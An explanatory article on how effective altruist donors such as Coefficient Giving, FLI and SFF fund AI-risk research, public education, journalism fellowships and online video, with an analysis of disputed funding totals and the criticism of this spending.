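# Effective altruist funding of AI advocacy and public education, and the criticism of it

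## Effective altruism, its donors and the turn to the public

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape in the late 2000s around the search for charities that save the most lives per dollar. Some members later concluded that advanced artificial intelligence is among the gravest dangers humanity faces. A handful of very rich donors, some of them committed effective altruists and others only sympathetic to the same causes, have funded work to reduce that danger. At first they funded mostly research and the training of specialists. Since about 2023, and more heavily in 2025 and 2026, they have also funded courses, journalism, online videos, advocacy groups and protest organisations that try to persuade the public. Most of the criticism concerns this later spending.

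### From malaria to machine intelligence

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities that do the most good. The name "effective altruism" followed in 2011. Effective altruists try to be efficient within a cause, as many charities do, but they also compare causes by asking how much good solving a problem would do, how much of it extra money would solve, and how much money it already gets. They count everyone's welfare equally, including that of strangers on other continents.

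If that equality extends to people who do not yet exist, the ranking of causes can change completely. In *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein explains that anything that could end humanity soon then demands attention, because even a slight improvement in the odds for countless generations adds up to an enormous good. To use made-up numbers, if a trillion people might live in the future, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average (10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶), which few health programmes could match. Effective altruists use the term "existential risks" for risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

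Nobody can measure either number. Extinction happens once or never, so grantmakers have no past cases to learn from, as Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They have to rely on indirect indicators, and which ones they choose depends on what they already believe about where the danger lies. This is awkward for a movement that began by measuring results. Still, the case for worrying about AI does not depend on the trillion future people. Anyone who thinks AI has even a few per cent chance of killing everyone within a few decades has enough reason to worry for the sake of people alive today.

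Effective altruists took up the fear of AI from a neighbouring community. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. By MIRI's account, he came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem, which is how to make such systems pursue the goals humans want them to pursue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study existential risks, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many new readers to the subject.

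Campos and Schiff date a shift of power in the small field of AI safety to 2015 and 2016, when people from effective altruism took the lead. They were generally less pessimistic than MIRI about whether engineers could make advanced AI safe. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, started an AI programme in 2016 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which quickly became the field's main source of grants. Strictly, "AI safety" covers any work to prevent harm from AI systems, though in this debate people often use it only for work to prevent catastrophe.

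### The donors, and who counts as "EA-linked"

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna recall a conversation with Karnofsky as a turning point. He told them that adding iodine to salt prevents a leading cause of intellectual disability, and they wondered how many other problems like that there were. *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an account by Stanford's philanthropy centre, PACS, of a conversation with Tuna, says that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own. Open Philanthropy did the foundation's work. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it took the name Coefficient Giving. A staff member wrote in *The Story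 Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history the organisation had served mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, and that it now works with many donors.

Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant process that supports work on existential risk. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a large gift in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up a foundation in 2021 and became a major funder of EA organisations. His giving ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022, before most of the public campaigning began.

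Bankman-Fried is the only one of these donors whose tie to the movement is simple. The Washington Post's *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* described the couple in 2014 as pioneers of effective altruism. Their own letter about their giving, which dates from the renaming in 2025, does not contain the phrase, but they write of "radical empathy" and of finding "important, neglected and tractable" opportunities, which is effective altruist method. In the same month Coefficient Giving told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that its relationship with EA had not changed and that it would keep funding the movement's community organisations. The couple have therefore distanced themselves from the movement more in their wording than in their grants.

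Tallinn is an easier case. In its introduction, Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)* (2018), published on the movement's own website, calls him an effective altruist "for many years". However, the Future of Life Institute, where Tallinn has sat on the board since its founding, denies any affiliation with effective altruism or with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that Buterin's gift was unconditional and that Buterin has no part in the institute's decisions.

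Buterin talks about effective altruists as a group he is not part of. In Wiblin's podcast interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024), he warned that "the kind of pausing that EAs want" would probably require something close to a global government, and that many factions would then try to seize control of it. Wiblin replied that EA has influenced both people at the forefront of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and people inside the companies that build AI, a situation he called bizarre. A donor's ties to effective altruism therefore do not show what that donor wants done about AI.

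"EA-linked donor" here means a person or body that identifies with effective altruism, or that gives through its institutions or alongside them. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried fit any reading of the term, and Moskovitz and Tuna fit through the institutions they fund. Buterin, who supported both FLI and MIRI in 2021, and FLI, as a grantmaker, qualify only because they give alongside the others. The drawback of this definition is that a slightly looser reading of "alongside" would include Elon Musk, who gave FLI $10 million in 2015 but has never joined the movement. However, a definition limited to people who call themselves effective altruists would leave out much of the money in dispute.

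### The turn to the public

For about a decade, these donors aimed at small and expert audiences. Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy's grants made possible training for young researchers, fellowships and internships, conferences, academic and independent research, and support for institutes such as MIRI. They call this an elite-led project and contrast it with the climate and animal welfare movements, whose founders presented their causes early on as social problems for everyone. The hard part of AI safety seemed to be technical, and a few companies employed most of the people who might solve it, so a mass audience had little to contribute.

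OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following spring, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent AI researchers, resigned from Google over his fears about AI. The heads of the leading AI companies also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Campos and Schiff, funders first moved money towards policy and governance. A growing part of the movement then took up public activism, hoping that public and political attention would counterbalance the AI industry's expanding influence.

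MIRI gave the fullest account of why a group would turn to the public. It had spent most of its history on research and on outreach to technical people, and its January 2024 strategy update gave two main reasons for changing course. The first was that its staff had lost hope that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time. A research push that began in 2017 had "largely failed", in the words of MIRI's leadership, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. The second was that people with no background in the subject had responded more sensibly than MIRI predicted to a podcast interview Yudkowsky gave in February 2023 and an article he wrote for *TIME* in March. The article became the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum later that year, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking those present for their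 probability of a doomsday scenario.

MIRI therefore thought that only an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI was likely to work. It believed governments would not sign one without much wider concern, so it planned to try to spread that concern. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI named broad public communication and policy change as its new top priority. In the communications strategy that followed, it wrote that policymakers and their staff are the main audience, but that reaching them alone is expensive and probably not enough. It reasoned that elected officials want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely the more the public calls for it.

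This argument is coherent, but one premise is weak. The evidence that the public was ready to listen was mostly reactions to two media appearances and a change in how prominent people talked. MIRI wrote that its policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of looked worse. One dissenter within MIRI, whose view it published with the update, thought research was still the institute's greater strength. The dissenter expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would win little political influence and would mainly put people off technical research.

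MIRI receives donations, though, and its reasons may differ from its donors'. Moskovitz and Tuna write only that they have funded preparation for "emerging threats", including increasingly powerful AI systems, and that they started years before ChatGPT. FLI, which both campaigns and funds others, is more explicit. It wants to engage a wide range of audiences about the risks of AI and the race to build systems that surpass human intelligence, offers grants for public outreach and advocacy, and argues that AI companies should have to meet safety standards like firms in any other industry.

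The public effort grew in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers of the kind MIRI's communications staff had planned the year before. Nolan and Forlini report that a year after the book came out, senior US defence officials were attacking effective altruism by name.

### Three kinds of campaigning, and three views of the money

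Donors have paid for at least three activities that people treat as one when they argue about "advocacy". Public education, such as a course or an explanatory video, gives people information or arguments about AI without asking them to back a particular measure. Advocacy in the narrower sense presses for a particular law or policy. Grassroots organising recruits ordinary people to act themselves, for example by writing to their representatives or joining a protest.

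In practice, education and advocacy overlap. MIRI planned introductory material that could pass for education, yet it described its communications work as support for its policy objective and asked its supporters to vote with the risks of AI in mind. It drew a firmer line at organising, writing that protests and demonstrations did not play to its strengths and that it was glad to see other groups making progress there.

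US law also sorts organisations by what they may do in politics. A charity, or 501(c)(3), is tax-exempt and may educate the public and lobby within limits, but it may not support candidates. An advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), is also tax-exempt but may lobby freely and do some election work, usually without naming its donors. A super PAC is a committee that may spend without limit on elections as long as it acts independently of the candidates, and it must name its donors. Groups with the same aims often divide the work between these forms. MIRI, a charity, wrote that its status somewhat limits its policy programmes and that it works closely with people at organisations "with different structures" that are freer to engage in advocacy.

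Some critics of this spending say it manufactures public fear, and that audiences often do not know who paid for what they are watching or reading. Others say the campaigns help AI companies by making their products seem more powerful, and draw attention away from other harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Defenders say the spending is ordinary philanthropy for a well-founded cause, and that much of it is on public record. The three groups disagree about whether audiences learn who paid, whether donors control the message, and whether the campaigns have changed public opinion.

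## How much money there is and how it is counted

Published totals for this giving range from half a billion dollars to $43 billion, mostly because people count different things. Some count only grants for work on AI risk, while others include gifts to any cause. The recent totals also mix money already spent with money promised or forecast, and they combine technical research with public campaigning, although most of the criticism is about the campaigning.

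### Weiss-Blatt's map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has spent years mapping the organisations that study existential risk from AI or campaign about it, and she concludes that they form a top-down movement. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited her research when he blamed "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI.

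Her October 2026 map gives a total of $2.879 billion. About $2.034 billion comes from Coefficient Giving, $486.2 million from what she calls the FLI network, and $216 million from SFF. Another $112.4 million comes from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, and $30 million from Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. These amounts add up to $2,878.6 million, which matches her total after rounding.

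However, these figures combine money already committed with money that was only forecast. More than $1 billion of the Coefficient figure is for 2026, which had not ended when Weiss-Blatt published. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, so a good part of the 2026 figure had been committed by October, but the rest was a forecast. Without the 2026 money, Weiss-Blatt's total falls to less than $1.88 billion.

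Funders also commit money before recipients spend it. Coefficient's renewed grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is $68 million over three years, and its latest support for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is more than $70 million over two. Recipients will spend much of Coefficient's 2026 commitments in later years.

Transfers between related organisations can also distort totals. When a charity moves money to a sister organisation, its tax return lists a grant, although no outside group has received anything. If the sister organisation then passes the money on, adding up both grants counts it twice. A figure for a "network" can include both internal transfers and payments to outsiders, so it is safer to treat the $486.2 million as a ceiling on what FLI and its affiliates have paid to outsiders.

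Weiss-Blatt left $868.4 million out of her total. Including it would have raised the total by 30%, to about $3.75 billion, so the total depends heavily on what is excluded. Some money has to be excluded because the same dollar often passes through several funders before it reaches anyone who does the work, and would otherwise be counted more than once.

Her earlier estimates were much lower, at half a billion dollars in 2023 and more than $1 billion in 2025. Part of the rise comes from a change in what she counted. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she explained that the data behind her $500 million and $883 million summaries did not include "FLI's $665 Million". She put the corrected totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. However, the $665 million is roughly what FLI received from Buterin in 2021, not what it has spent. Her 2026 figure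 for FLI is $486.2 million. If that replaces the $665 million in the $1.5 billion total, her count has grown from about $1.37 billion to $2.88 billion, and Coefficient's commitments for 2026 account for about two-thirds of the growth.

### A count from inside the field

People who seek or give grants in AI safety keep their own tallies. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives early figures of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated the 2019 figure from Open Philanthropy's grants database. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists eleven funders with their 2025 giving and expected 2026 giving. The table compares the bulletin's figures with Weiss-Blatt's, in millions of dollars.

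| Funder | Weiss-Blatt, total to 2026 | *AI safety funder bulletin*, 2025 | *AI safety funder bulletin*, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2,034 | 400 | 1,000 |
| FLI network | 486.2 | not listed | not listed |
| SFF | 216 | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 112.4 | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Longview Philanthropy | not in her five | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | not in her five | 0 | 250 |
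| Five smaller funders | not in her five | 19 | 30 |
| Sum | 2,878.6 | 554 | 1,780 |

The two lists do not cover the same funders. The bulletin has no row for FLI, one of the main funders of public campaigning. It has rows for Longview, which mostly advises rich donors on where to give, and for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Few people would call the OpenAI Foundation an effective altruist donor, so its money belongs in a total for AI safety but not in one for the movement.

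The forecasts for 2026 are also uncertain. The bulletin's compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses and warns that some money appears in more than one row. The Longview figure is twice what the organisation reported for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation figure is a guess at how much will go to AI safety from a planned $1 billion for several causes. Even so, spending on AI safety in 2025 was clearly in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and it will about triple in 2026 if the forecasts are roughly right.

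Schmidt's inclusion on such lists is questionable. Weiss-Blatt's $30 million equals the bulletin's $10 million for 2025 plus its $20 million estimate for 2026, so it probably also includes a forecast. The money goes to academics. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* mentions a $500,000 Schmidt award to three of the university's researchers for AI safety work and another of $92,364 for work on language models. Schmidt Sciences also funds research that speeds AI up. These grants seem to have little to do with a campaign to frighten the public.

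### The $43 billion figure

The largest total comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, published in 2026 by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It counts $5.9 billion that the group says a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic has already spent, plus $37.8 billion that they have publicly promised.

The main objection to the $5.9 billion figure is that most of the money has nothing to do with AI. The biggest item is $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient, which is close to everything Coefficient had given to any cause when the report came out. Ohio State University put Coefficient's total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) gives a later figure of $7 billion. Coefficient is a major funder of global health and farm animal welfare, and in July 2026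 it announced that $1 billion of that year's funding would go to charities that GiveWell recommends, such as those that prevent malaria.

The AI share is easier to judge fairly from Weiss-Blatt's own numbers. If Coefficient's AI giving totals $2.034 billion, and more than $1 billion of that is for 2026, then about $1 billion came earlier, or roughly a quarter of the $3.9 billion. The share has been rising. Berger (2026) wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so the $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding was about a third. The same problem affects a smaller total in Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, which says that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025. If Coefficient is one of the six, most of that money went to causes other than AI.

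The Bull Moose total also includes political donations. The report puts the network's political giving at over $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion total, with 99.8% going to Democrats. It includes among the donors Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, the co-founders of LinkedIn and Netflix, whose political interests go well beyond AI. Yet in the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti wrote that the groups had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". His own organisation's summary contradicts this, because it includes spending on malaria nets, which are not a left-wing cause.

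The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises the *New York Post* for repeating these totals deceptively. It also notes that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which President Trump gave $1 million. Those ties are a reason to check the totals, which are wrong mainly because of what they include. The $5.9 billion figure is several times higher than actual spending on AI risk and overstates spending on persuasion by even more, though it may be close to the amount that some very rich people have given away.

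### How much went to public campaigning

Weiss-Blatt's five components and the bulletin's rows both divide the money by donor. Dividing it by purpose would mean going through the grants that Coefficient and SFF publish, and those that FLI and other charities list in their tax returns, and assigning each one to research, training, policy work or public campaigning. 80,000 Hours used a grants database in this way to get its total for 2019. The purpose of a grant is harder to establish than the donor, because many grants pay for everything an organisation does. A donation to MIRI, for example, may support research or a book for general readers. A course on AI risk can also fit more than one category, since its funder regards it as training but it serves as public education for someone who takes it out of curiosity.

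A cruder method is to classify each donor's total by what that donor mostly supports. Macroscopic's past grantees include a New York University programme on minds and ethics, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Institute for Law and AI, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences probably pay for almost no public campaigning.

Coefficient also leans heavily towards research. The four AI grants it highlighted in its 2026 announcement total more than $308 million, nearly a third of what it planned to commit that year: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research; the grants to Redwood and Epoch; and $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient chose these examples itself, so they are not a fair sample, but they are large enough to limit what is left for anything else.

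FLI and SFF are more likely to pay for persuasion, FLI partly through its outreach grants. According to the bulletin, Tallinn's priorities for SFF include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and "off-switches", all of which need political support. They also include safety controls built into hardware, which need engineers.

If public education and advocacy received 5% of Coefficient's money, a quarter of FLI's and SFF's, and nothing from the other two, they received 0.05 × $2,034 million + 0.25 × ($486.2 million + $216 million) ≈ $277 million, or about 10% of Weiss-Blatt's total. With 15% and three-quarters instead, the figure is about $832 million, or 29%. These percentages are assumptions meant to bracket the plausible cases, not figures from the grant records. Coefficient's share matters most, since every ten percentage points add about $203 million. Campaigning probably received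 a minority of the money, though that was still hundreds of millions of dollars. Critics who quote the full $2.9 billion as a propaganda budget therefore exaggerate several times over, but the campaigning is too large for defenders to call trivial.

Going through the grants one by one would only partly narrow this range. Coefficient does not publish every grant, and the bulletin's compiler could not say how much the unpublished AI safety grants came to. The published figures for 2025 also differ. The bulletin lists about $400 million, while Coefficient reports $351 million, perhaps because its figure leaves out its AI policy grants. Longview directs other people's money, and the bulletin has no count of its grants. Tax returns describe a grant's purpose in a few words at most, and those covering 2026 will not appear until 2027 or later. Gifts from individuals to advocacy nonprofits may leave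 no public record, so the records are weakest for political advocacy, where critics most want to see them.

### Money still to come

Nobody has set aside the $37.8 billion in the Bull Moose total. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gave the same figure in early 2026. Transformer, a news publication that discloses Coefficient as its main funder, started from investors' valuation of Anthropic at the time, $380 billion. *Forbes* had estimated that each of the seven co-founders owned about 1.8% of the company, and all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That makes about $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion together. Without rounding each founder's share, the total is $38.3 billion, so the Bull Moose Project probably took the number from Transformer or rounded at the same step.

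The founders' pledges are worth about a tenth of Anthropic (7 × 1.8% × 80%), whatever the company's value. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June, which puts the pledges at about $97 billion. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a value of $1.5 trillion, which raises the pledges to about $151 billion. These later figures are somewhat too high, because the founders' percentages shrink whenever the company issues new shares. Even so, the expected gifts roughly quadrupled in nine months without any new pledges.

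Besides the founders, many employees hold shares, and Anthropic has matched their donations generously. Some early investors also fund AI safety. Macroscopic, for example, bought shares in Anthropic's first two main funding rounds and plans to give about $100 million in 2026, after giving $30 million the year before. The OpenAI Foundation has the largest holding. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the foundation's 26% of OpenAI at about $220 billion. Smith reports Ransohoff's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic together as $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.

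Shares can't fund anything until their owners sell them or give them to someone who can sell them. While Anthropic was private, its staff depended on occasional offers to buy, such as one for up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. The stock market listing gives them a regular way to sell, though *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that they could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day. The share price can also change sharply within hours. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported an opening price of $111.50, up from the $83 that buyers in the offering had paid, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion. A fall of the same size would cut the value of the founders' pledges by tens of billions of dollars.

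How fast the donors will give is even less certain. Ransohoff assumed that they would spend about 10% of their assets a year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this would mean around $40 billion a year, or four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate with Berger in Asterisk, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich replied that rich people have usually given away only 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year. On assets of $400 billion, 1.5% is $6 billion. Reich worried especially about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a working charity. Berger was less worried because he believed such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich also thought the estimate might be too low, because people who expect AI to transform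 the world within ten years have little reason to wait.

Only part of this money will go to AI safety. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) predicts that well over $100 billion will become available for philanthropy and that much of it will pass through a few advisers such as Coefficient and Longview. Berger expects the new donors to defer to organisations like his for well under half of it, partly because about half belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions. Even donors who follow effective altruist advisers may fund other causes, such as malaria medicine, instead of AI safety.

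Public campaigns against AI companies may receive little of the money from Anthropic's staff, because the staff's wealth depends on Anthropic. Transformer expects these donors to favour safety research, outside evaluations and politicians who support AI regulation, and thinks PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much. If that is right, total spending on AI safety could grow several times over while the groups that want to halt AI development still depend on Tallinn, FLI and small donors.

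## Funding for courses, journalism and online video

Coefficient Giving funds courses, student groups, podcasts and videos through one category of grants, which it calls "capacity-building". According to *Open call*, UC Santa Cruz's copy of the funder's invitation to applicants, Coefficient wants to help new people start working on the risks of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It also wants to support people already in the field and contribute to discussion of the technology's possible benefits and harms.

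The emphasis on recruitment explains the size of the grants for teaching, because recruiters need a few thousand capable people rather than the millions of ordinary viewers a campaign needs. Video also began partly as a recruiting tool but has since moved towards a mass audience. Coefficient Giving seems to want more public communication. In December 2025 it advertised for someone to build "strategic communications capacity" among groups working on AI governance.

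### Courses, career advice and student groups

BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety. Good Ventures lists a three-year grant to BlueDot of $25,649,888, made in 2025, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) recommended. The money is general support, so BlueDot can spend it on anything that serves its mission of building a workforce to navigate transformative AI safely. Most students start with a course on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time over several.

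BlueDot Impact reports more than 10,000 alumni and says a quarter of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. BlueDot decides which roles count as impactful, and many students were probably already planning to change careers when they enrolled, so it is hard to know how many of those jobs the courses led to. Students also choose to spend 25 hours on a course, which makes them unlikely targets for covert persuasion.

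80,000 Hours, the careers charity, reaches a much wider audience. In 2024 its website had 6.6 million visits, its newsletter had over 560,000 subscribers, and its advisers held about 1,300 calls with individuals. In early 2025 it narrowed its main effort to helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts the donations it had received by January 2026 at about £45 million, including over £20 million from Coefficient. It lists Jaan Tallinn as giving between £100,000 and £400,000.

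Open Philanthropy lists thirteen grants to 80,000 Hours up to 2025, totaling $39.4 million. Four of them, worth $10.6 million, were specifically for marketing.

Student groups cost far less. Open Philanthropy offered to pay for food, event supplies, publicity and room hire for university groups concerned with global catastrophic risks, and groups commonly asked for $2,000 to $10,000 a year. The programme closed on 22 July 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding*. Coefficient now sends effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism and AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024.

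In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos promised student organisers mentoring and about as much money as before. Groups without a legal entity get a payment card with a spending cap. The programme has since grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Kairos (2026) then announced $50 million from Coefficient over two years. Student groups will get only part of this, because Kairos also does other work, mostly research training, workshops and help for new organisations. In the same announcement, Kairos thanked Coefficient's staff for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans.

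### Journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs a fellowship that places early-career journalists in established newsrooms and pays their salaries. It also gives freelancers and staff reporters grants for particular stories.

The Tarbell Fellowship began at another organisation, Training for Good. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* reproduces Open Philanthropy's record of a $999,000 grant for it. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Tarbell's later funders, including Coefficient, SFF, FLI and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to build the effective altruism movement. It also lists some donors outside effective altruist circles, such as the foundation of economist Robert Shiller and his wife. Coefficient is the largest donor, and FLI and SFF have each given between $100,000 and $1 million.

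The *Washington Examiner*'s "Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue" argued against the Tarbell fellowship in 2025. Tarbell had placed fellows at outlets including Bloomberg, *TIME*, the *Guardian*, NBC News and the *Los Angeles Times*, and its cohort had grown from seven in 2024 to sixteen in 2025. Newsrooms short of money have a reason to accept reporters whose salaries someone else pays. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing large layoffs.

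The *Examiner* also read the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. This is weak evidence that donors bought the coverage, because any reporter who covers AI writes about regulation, and the *Examiner* did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Its list of alarming topics includes deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centres' electricity use. Some critics of effective altruism say the movement's money draws attention away from these harms. The *Examiner* also found some favourable stories and pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers, which would tilt coverage towards bad news regardless of who paid the reporter.

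An even weaker example in the *Examiner* is Open Philanthropy's $1 million grant to The Argument, a centre-left publication, for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. The *Examiner* mentioned the grant alongside several articles in The Argument that criticised AI companies, but the grant's stated purpose was to support writing in favour of growth.

The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account of the story grants, is named for the average Tarbell pays per funded article. It argues that whoever decides which pitches get thousands of dollars and which get nothing exercises editorial power before anything is written. This is a better argument for donor influence, and it doesn't depend on anyone interfering with the copy. Tarbell's independence rules don't answer it, since they mostly concern what happens after the award.

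The criteria for the grants give the argument some support. Tarbell's appeal to donors, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, promises reporting on "current & future harms" from the most advanced models, on the inner workings of AI companies and on their lobbying. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, lists six subjects for the round that opened in June 2026, with grants of $1,000 to $20,000:

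- accountability reporting on the leading AI companies
- AI policy and politics
- explainers and analysis
- AI in governments and militaries
- effects on work
- developments in China

Most of these are ordinary beats on which a reporter could write a favourable story. But none covers what AI does for medicine or science, and a journalist who wanted to investigate an AI system that works well would have to pitch the story as an explainer.

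In its defence, Tarbell says it keeps donors away from editorial decisions. Cillian Crosson, its executive director, told the *Examiner* that fellows and their newsrooms have "complete autonomy from Tarbell", and the centre says it selects fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, regardless of their views. Recipients of its story grants control their own reporting, and a panel of journalists judges the applications. Creative Writing News names panel members including Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, and Sharon Weinberger, a national security editor at the *Wall Street Journal*.

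The judges also include Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* describes it as a project of Tarbell that retains editorial independence from its funders. A panel that includes the editor of Tarbell's own publication is not fully independent of Tarbell, even if Hashim judges pitches fairly. According to the Dossier, Tarbell's staff also make the final choice when the judges disagree.

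The rules probably prevent a donor from ordering or blocking a story, since the host newsroom's editors decide what a fellow publishes. The funding can still increase the number of reporters who investigate AI companies, and Tarbell tells donors that this is its purpose. The clearest conflict of interest so far arose when NBC's fellow reported on accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics. One of those critics, FLI, is also a Tarbell donor. NBC told its readers about the connection, but one of the main disputes is over how often audiences learn of such ties.

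### From studios to sponsored creators

Open Philanthropy began paying for online video well before the release of ChatGPT. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy started funding Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated videos about AI risk, rationality and effective altruism. A month later it turned to Kurzgesagt, a German studio with one of the largest educational channels on YouTube. The funder's published records give these amounts:

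| Recipient | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | November 2021 | $285,000 | Animation costs |
| Kurzgesagt | December 2021 | $2,649,936 | New videos and translations over two years |
| Kurzgesagt | March 2022 | $2,978,000 | Short clips for TikTok and YouTube Shorts |
| Rational Animations | May 2023 | $1,000,000 | Animation costs |
| Rational Animations | February 2024 | $1,495,355 | Animation costs over two years |

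Kurzgesagt received funding mainly for videos on subjects other than AI. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* gives the subject as topics relevant to effective altruism and to improving humanity's long-run future. Under the second contract, according to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content* (2022), only some of the clips would feature those topics. Open Philanthropy also gave Should We Studio $2.32 million for animated introductions to effective altruism. The Rational Animations grants explicitly include AI, though Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024) lists the last one under growing the community of people who work on catastrophic risks.

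These records are incomplete. Kurzgesagt worked under contract, and Open Philanthropy typically does not publish its contracts, though it made an exception for these two. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Chen and Abramovitch ran into a similar gap when estimating what Rational Animations had cost. They found $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the foundation linked to FTX, then added about 10% for gifts they could not see. The channel told them the true total was $4,395,132, so their estimate was about a fifth too low even with that allowance.

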